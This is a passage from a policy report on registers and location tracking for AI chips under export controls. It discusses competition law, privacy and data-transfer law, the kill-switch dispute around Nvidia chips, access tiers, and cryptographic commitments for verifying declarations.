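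A chip designer's location also affects its ability to compete. CSIS thought tracking might help Israeli companies, which could present themselves as neutral suppliers. But Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers can't qualify as "authorized" under the new foundry rules, so those without approved status face immediate disruption. An Israeli designer that reports accurately could therefore still lose foundry time to an American competitor.

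Nvidia's own tracking requirement applies only to neoclouds outside the United States. The journalist Moran names the Australian company IREN and the Dutch company Nebius as firms it could affect, and reports that their shares rose about 9% after the announcement. Investors evidently didn't expect serious harm, although other news may also have moved the shares.

### When competitors may share reports

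A register collects information that competitors normally keep from each other, such as who their customers are and how much spare capacity they have. Suppose two neoclouds charge $2 per chip-hour, and one considers cutting its price to $1.80 to win a tenant that rents 1,000 chips. If its rival would see the tenant's move in the register within a week and match the price, the cut would gain little, so neither firm cuts its price. The tenant then pays about $1.75 million a year more than it would at the lower price.

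European competition law has dealt with a similar register before. British tractor dealers had to file a form with the transport department to register each tractor they sold. A data company used these forms to tell eight manufacturers how many tractors each of their rivals had sold, even in individual dealers' territories. The European Commission ruled against the scheme in 1992, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in *John Deere v Commission* (1998). The market had only a few large sellers, and the exchange let them watch each other too closely. The Commission didn't have to prove that the exchange had raised prices.

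American courts usually weigh the actual or likely effects of an information exchange, and they treat it most harshly if it is part of an agreement on prices. Both systems are more suspicious of an exchange when the market has few sellers and the data are recent, detailed and about named firms. Chip sales and cloud rentals could easily meet all these conditions.

Reporting to a regulator because the law requires it doesn't normally breach competition law, since the firms haven't agreed anything with each other. This protection doesn't cover extra information they share voluntarily. OHGOOD would face more legal risk than a government register if it began as a private organisation, before any law required companies to take part.

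The danger is smaller if companies send their raw data to a neutral body that none of them controls and whose staff would not pass the data on. If the body publishes statistics, it should combine the companies' data and delay publication. Guidance that the US antitrust agencies issued for health care in 1996 gives useful benchmarks: a third party should collect the data, the data should be more than three months old, and each statistic should cover at least five providers, none of which accounts for more than 25% of it. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, so meeting these conditions no longer guarantees safety from antitrust action.

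Chip makers would fail the 25% test because Nvidia has most of the market. AMD could subtract its own sales from a published total and get a good estimate of Nvidia's. A three-month delay may also be too short for cloud rentals, because a tenant's three-year contract would still be running. The register could publish national totals once a year and leave out any country with fewer than five providers.

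Competitors can sometimes legally share information to prevent fraud. In the 1920s, American cement makers promised builders a fixed price for the cement needed for a particular job. Some builders ordered the full amount from several makers and used the surplus elsewhere. To stop this, the makers shared information about these contracts, which the Supreme Court allowed in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925). Chip sellers could make a similar case for comparing orders when the orders for one data centre seem to far exceed what it can house.

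The register would be safer if it gave sellers only a yes or no answer on whether a data centre has room for, say, 5,000 more chips, because they wouldn't learn who else had sold to the data centre or at what price. Each seller should also decide for itself whether to refuse a customer, because an agreement among competitors to refuse one could count as an illegal boycott. If BIS puts the customer on the Entity List, every seller has to follow the same rule without any agreement between them.

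## Privacy, trade secrets and security

Competitors, burglars, foreign spies, tax inspectors and journalists could all use the information in a chip register. A firm that expects its entries to leak has a reason to leave things out even if it has never diverted a chip.

### What the records reveal

Some people buy a high-end chip for their own use. A burglar could use an entry with their name and delivery address to find $40,000 worth of hardware.

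The entries show how much computing power an AI developer has and, through its rentals, what it plans to do. If a developer with 20,000 chips reserves another 50,000 from March, its rivals can guess roughly when it will start training its next large model. Rentals can also reveal other tenants' secrets, since a drug company that suddenly rents 5,000 chips is probably working on something new.

Power data can be even more revealing. In *The Chip Security Act: Separating Fact From Fiction*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, notes that a chip's power use can reveal training schedules and that operators already log it for every chip. The group argues that confirming a chip's location is much less intrusive than the monitoring Nvidia already sells. Location data is less intrusive, but customers could refuse Nvidia's monitoring, and foreign neoclouds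 will soon lose that choice.

A list of data centres could also help an enemy find military and intelligence sites. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, points out that American chip makers sell the same chips at home and to allies. Anyone who found a flaw in the location system might therefore be able to locate chips in government, military and critical-infrastructure computers.

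These risks change the sums for honest firms. In Becker's formula, a firm compares the expected fine with its gain from breaking the rule. An honest firm earns nothing from diversion, but by staying out of the register it avoids the risk of a leak. If it cares only about money, it will report when

p × F ≥ k × L

Here p is the chance of punishment for not reporting, F is the fine, k is the chance that the entry leaks, and L is the firm's loss from a leak. Suppose a developer would lose $100 million if rivals learned about its new cluster, and it puts the chance of a leak at 10%. Reporting then costs it $10 million on average. If the chance of punishment is 15%, the fine for not reporting has to be at least $67 million to outweigh that. If better security cuts the chance of a leak to 1%, a fine of $6.7 million is enough.

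Firms have some reason to worry about the security of data they give BIS. In 2006, hackers working through Chinese servers broke into the BIS network, and the agency replaced hundreds of computers, according to *The Washington Post*. BIS said it had no evidence of lost data. In 2023, hackers based in China got into the email account of Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, who oversaw BIS.

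### What the law protects

The Export Control Reform Act requires the Commerce Department to keep licence applications, its decisions on them and evidence from its investigations confidential, unless the Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. The monthly reports under the November 2026 rule aren't clearly covered, because exporters file them instead of applying for a licence. Freedom-of-information law probably protects them anyway, since it exempts confidential business information. An explicit promise of confidentiality would still reassure firms and would take BIS almost no effort.

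American law also limits how officials can inspect a firm's records. Los Angeles required hotels to keep a list of their guests and show it to any police officer who asked. A hotel keeper who refused could be jailed for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the duty to show the list on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. The ruling did not affect the duty to keep the list.

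By the same reasoning, Congress could make American data centres keep records of their chips and tenants. To see those records without the operator's consent, an inspector would normally need a warrant, or a subpoena that the operator could challenge before complying. The Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries, but it has recognised only four: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. Cloud computing has much less history of close regulation than these industries.

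A court challenge gives a dishonest operator time to alter its records. In *Patel*, the Court said that police who suspect tampering can guard a hotel's guest list until the hearing. This works for a paper register but not very well for a database with copies in several countries. Inspectors who need to arrive unannounced could ask a judge for a warrant without telling the operator.

It is less clear how far the government can require regular reports about customers. The Supreme Court upheld banks' duty to report large cash transactions in 1974. But in 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that would have made Airbnb hand over data about its hosts every month, finding that it probably violated the Fourth Amendment. A monthly list of every cloud tenant would closely resemble what the Airbnb law required, so a report limited to very large tenants would be easier to defend in court.

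A firm outside the United States may break its own country's law by answering American questions. China's Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign law-enforcement agency without the Chinese government's approval. A Chinese company that wants to rent chips in Osaka might therefore say it can't send ownership records to a supplier that will show them to BIS. Swiss law makes it a crime to give a business secret to a foreign government or company, although the owner of the secret can often consent.

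### A French provider with American servers

Suppose a French cloud provider with 60 corporate tenants orders $40 million of servers from an American supplier, and the supplier asks who owns the tenants. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects the supplier to keep records of the data centre's customer checks and to resolve any refusal before it ships the servers.

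Most of the information a cloud provider would report about its tenants isn't personal data. The GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, protects people and not companies, so it doesn't stop the provider from naming a tenant's corporate parent. The provider's contracts might prevent this if they promise confidentiality. The provider can write new contracts that allow disclosure, but it needs permission from existing tenants.

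Five of the tenants are family businesses, and their owners' names are personal data. The GDPR lets a firm process personal data to meet a legal obligation under EU or member-state law, but not under American law. The provider would instead have to argue that its interest in buying the servers outweighs the owners' interest in privacy. It would also have to tell the owners it was sending their data, and send no more than necessary.

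The provider then needs a lawful way to send the names to the United States. This is easiest if the supplier has joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, under which American companies promise to protect Europeans' data. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, but the EU's highest court had struck down its two predecessors, partly because American intelligence agencies had too much access to the data. A provider that transfers data unlawfully can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

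A French law of 1968 also creates a problem for the provider if BIS opens an investigation and asks it for documents directly. The law generally forbids firms to hand over commercial information as evidence for foreign proceedings, except through the channels set out in treaties. American courts give this law little weight, and the Supreme Court held in 1987 that they can still order a French company to produce evidence.

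The provider can avoid most of this trouble because the supplier needs to know only whether any tenant has a parent company in China or another restricted country, and how many chips that tenant uses. An auditor in Paris could read the ownership files and certify the answer for each of the 60 tenants without any owner's name leaving France. At €50,000, the audit would add roughly 0.1% to the cost of the order. The rule requires "sufficient" information, which seems to allow such a certificate, but a careful supplier would want BIS to confirm that in writing.

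Accepting certificates from auditors would also help BIS tell which firms have something to hide. At present, a provider with a secret Chinese tenant can refuse to answer and cite the GDPR, and its refusal looks the same as an honest firm's. It would not have that excuse for turning away an auditor. The supplier or BIS should choose the auditor, for the reasons that the pollution audits in Gujarat illustrate.

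### The backdoor dispute

Some buyers worry more about the tracking system giving their chips a back door (a hidden way around a device's security) or a kill switch that could shut them down remotely than about who reads the records.

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over fears that the H20 chip could be tracked or shut down remotely. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips have back doors, Fortune (2025) reported. The Chip Security Act was therefore already causing trouble for Nvidia more than a year before Congress was close to passing it. But China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the episode is weak evidence about buyers elsewhere.

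CSIS offers a better comparison, with the American F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have cancelled or reconsidered purchases of the jet, partly because they feared that the United States could control it through its software. Rising costs also played a part.

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) argues that a built-in kill switch is a permanent flaw that hackers would eventually find, and that Nvidia's chips run hospital scanners and air-traffic systems as well as AI models. It compares building in a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. But it accepts optional software that the user controls.

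Fleet Intelligence fitted that description while it was optional, but it won't once foreign neoclouds have to install it. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* reported that the optional version had no kill switch. Nvidia will be able to use the software to confirm chips' identities and locations during BIS inspections, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

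In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) notes that Nvidia has made Fleet Intelligence open source, so suspicious customers can at least read the code. At least some buyers will accept tracking in return for chips. Martin quotes a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with customers in Malaysia, who says his company will gladly promise to install the tool if this helps customers get approved.

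Critics of tracking often cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while leaving the government a way to listen in. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it. Only one commercial phone used the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. CSIS says European and Asian firms used privacy as a selling point for rival products.

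The Clipper chip is a poor comparison for a location check based on a timed signal, because it gave the government a way to read private messages, while a location check only needs the chip to sign a number. A kill switch is different from both, since it needs a command that stops the chip. The critics have a stronger argument when they say that any program that communicates with the internet can have bugs. A flaw could let an attacker into the server, and old chips might keep running the faulty version for years. Independent testing would reduce this risk, as would a program that only sends messages out and never accepts incoming connections.

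The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also objects to a study that the original Senate bill would have required, on ways to "modify the functionality" of chips that smugglers had obtained, because it sees this as a step towards a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the Act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) This keeps the Commerce Department from using the Act to demand a kill switch, but it doesn't stop a chip maker from adding one, and it can't bind a later Congress.

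A clear ban would reassure buyers more. Even then, they would have to trust the chip maker, which writes and approves the low-level software that runs its chips and could in principle send out an update that disables them. A government that fears a shutdown order from Washington therefore already faces most of that risk, with or without location checks. Bill Foster's planned licensing bill would make the risk much greater, because an advanced chip would need a valid licence to connect.

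### Who can see the register

A register can protect its data by limiting who sees it or by collecting less of it. Each approach makes some false reports harder to find.

| Design | What it hides | What it costs in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | Almost nothing | Little, unless firms stop reporting |
| Tiered access | Entries from the public and competitors | Outsiders can't spot false entries |
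| Exemption for small purchases | Names of gamers and other small buyers | Smugglers can split their orders |
| Timed signals only | What the chips compute | No information about tenants |
| Cryptographic commitments | Everything, until an inspector asks | Investigators can't search the entries |

OHGOOD would make the whole register public by default. Its designers argue that openness leaves fewer places to hide dangerous work, helps researchers and builds trust. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes the locations of its members' nuclear reactors. That comparison favors their case, because reactors are hard to hide and already known to people nearby, whereas a company has good reason to keep secret how many chips it plans to rent.

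Tax records show that publicity can help or hurt accurate reporting. Norway made everyone's reported income searchable online in 2001. Erlend Bø, Joel Slemrod and Thor Thoresen found in *Taxes on the Internet* (2015) that business owners then reported about 3% more income in places where the information had previously been hard to get. They presumably worried that neighbours would notice a big house and a small reported income. If chip registrations were public, competitors and journalists could likewise notice a large data centre with few registered chips.

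Japan published information only about taxpayers above a threshold, until it ended the system in the mid-2000s. *The Effect of Public Disclosure on Reported Taxable Income* (Hasegawa et al., 2013) found that some people and companies just above the threshold under-reported to stay off the list. Similarly, a register that published only owners of more than 1,000 chips would tempt a firm with 1,050 to report 50 fewer.

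In Europe, a fully public register that named companies' real owners might also be unlawful. The EU's highest court ruled in November 2022 that giving the general public access to this information interfered too much with the owners' privacy. Since then, journalists and others have generally had to show a legitimate interest to get access.

Tiered access is probably the better starting point. The regulator would see every entry, foreign governments in a treaty would see national totals and the entries they were entitled to check, and approved researchers would see data without names. The public could still help through a lookup service. Lava, for example, could have entered the identifiers of the 32 chips it found at Chinese internet addresses. The service would have alerted the regulator to any chip registered in another country without revealing its owner to Lava. Identifiers would have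 to be long random numbers so that no one could try them all.

Military and intelligence sites need even stricter confidentiality. An inspector with a security clearance could count their chips and report only the total to the register. This would leave out little that export controls need. Under a treaty, however, these sites would be the best place to hide chips, so governments would have to find a way to let foreign inspectors check the totals.

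Exempting small purchases protects the buyers least involved in AI training. Even the order number that OHGOOD would keep counts as personal data under the GDPR if the retailer can connect it to a customer. But the exemption also lets a smuggler avoid reporting by buying in small lots. If purchases of up to 8 chips were exempt, the reseller in the earlier examples could get its 2,500 chips through 313 orders. A retailer should notice so many similar orders, provided that somebody audits it.

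Timed signals reveal little about each chip. Dorsey emphasises that companies would only have to detect and report possible diversion, and wouldn't have to surrender customers' data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimates that the signals locate a chip to within about 50 miles, which hinders investigators but keeps the exact address private. A full set of replies is more sensitive, because 10,000 chips answering from one remote valley would reveal a large data centre. The system's operator could record only that each chip passed and delete the raw timings after a few months, but investigators would then be unable to re-examine old replies if they discovered a new way of faking them.

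Supporters of the bill say companies would keep location data to themselves unless they found evidence of diversion or tampering. That would avoid creating a central target for hackers. But Huizenga's June text would let the Commerce Department build a register of locations and users, so this protection depends on the department's choices.

### Proving a record without showing it

A cryptographic commitment lets a firm lock in a record now and reveal it later, without being able to change it in between. Suppose a firm writes on 31 March that its data centre has 10,000 chips, and adds a random 40-digit number. It runs this text through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short string of characters, and sends only that string to the register.

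Nobody can work back from the string to the text. If a regulator asks in September, the data centre hands over the text with its random number, and the regulator runs the formula again. If the data centre has changed 10,000 to 9,000 in the meantime, the string will be different. Without the random number, anyone could try every count from 0 to 100,000 in less than a second and see which one matched.

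Commitments work well with sampling. A data centre with 10,000 chips makes a separate commitment for each one, and an inspector picks 150 at random and asks to see those entries and the chips. If 2% of the chips are missing, the inspector has a 95% chance of picking at least one of them, and the other 9,850 entries stay secret.

Another kind of commitment, which Torben Pedersen published in 1991, lets a regulator check a total without seeing the figures behind it. Take two firms, one with 3,000 chips and one with 4,000. Working in thousands, each firm picks a secret random number, say 5 for the first and 2 for the second. Each then calculates 2^chips × 3^random, divides by 23, and publishes only the remainder:

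- First firm: 2^3 × 3^5 = 1,944, which leaves a remainder of 12
- Second firm: 2^4 × 3^2 = 144, which leaves a remainder of 6

The firms then reveal that they have 7,000 chips in total, entered as 7, and that their random numbers add up to 7. The regulator multiplies the two published remainders, 12 × 6 = 72, which leaves 3 when divided by 23. It then calculates 2^7 × 3^7 = 279,936, which also leaves 3, so the total is right. If the firms had claimed only 6,000 chips with the same random numbers, the second calculation would have left 13 instead of 3.

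Numbers this small make cheating easy, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. They also need a proof that no firm has committed to a negative number of chips, which would lower the total. With only two firms, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's, so the method protects secrets only when three or more firms take part.

Governments could use cryptographic commitments to exchange information under a treaty before they trust each other. Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed this for nuclear weapons in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019). A country would commit to a full declaration of its warheads and sites at the start, then reveal it piece by piece as relations improved. It couldn't change the unrevealed parts after learning what the other side knew.

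Commitments also help with the problem that *Patel* creates for American inspectors. A data centre that has already committed to its records can't alter them undetected, even if it spends three weeks challenging a subpoena in court. Once the court has ruled, the law would have to treat a refusal to open a commitment as seriously as a false entry, because otherwise a firm with something to hide would claim to have lost the random number needed to open it.

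A firm can make a cryptographic commitment to a false record, and only a check of the chips will expose it. Investigators also can't search sealed entries, so they couldn't add up one developer's rentals from 14 cloud providers. Commitments therefore suit details that inspectors need only occasionally, such as a chip's exact rack or the purpose of a rental. The regulator still needs to see the owner's name and the number of chips.

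### Making leaks and misuse expensive

Reporting firms can't see how carefully the register's staff handle their data, so a promise of confidentiality is more convincing if whoever breaks it is penalized.

If the register had to pay the developer in the first example $100 million after a leak, the developer would lose nothing by reporting its cluster, and the register would have a strong reason to spend money on security. But full compensation could tempt a firm to leak its own data and claim the money. The register should therefore log each time someone opens an entry and give each reader a slightly different copy, so that an investigator can trace a leak. It could also pay somewhat less than the full loss.

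Federal employees who reveal confidential business information without authority can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year. American tax law is harsher, with prison terms of up to five years, and it lets taxpayers sue the government for at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure, even a negligent one. In January 2024 a court sentenced Charles Littlejohn, a contractor at the tax authority, to the full five years for leaking the tax returns of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people. A chip register should follow the same rules as tax returns, since its entries can be worth far more than most returns.

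Lawful reuse of reported data can discourage reporting as much as a leak. In April 2025 the US tax authority agreed to share some taxpayers' addresses with immigration officials. Many undocumented immigrants had paid tax on the understanding that this wouldn't happen. The Budget Lab at Yale estimated that the resulting loss of trust could lead to about $300 billion in unpaid tax over ten years. The figure depends on assumptions about behaviour, but it is hard to doubt that less tax would be paid.

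Chip owners might fear that officials will use the register in tariff negotiations or tax audits, or to help a favoured American competitor. The law could let officials use it only to find diverted or unreported chips and to enforce rules on AI training, and require a court order for any other use. Officials would lose some leads, for instance when a false entry points to tax fraud, but the restriction would be worthwhile if it persuaded more firms to report truthfully.

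Under a treaty, no court could punish a foreign government for misusing what its inspectors learned. The United Nations had this problem in Iraq. Newspapers reported in early 1999 that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections there to listen in on Iraqi communications. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying and had already stopped cooperating with them, and UN weapons inspectors didn't return until November 2002. The parties to a chip treaty could lower the risk of misuse by using inspection equipment that both sides have examined, and by letting inspectors take only the chips' signed replies out of a data centre.
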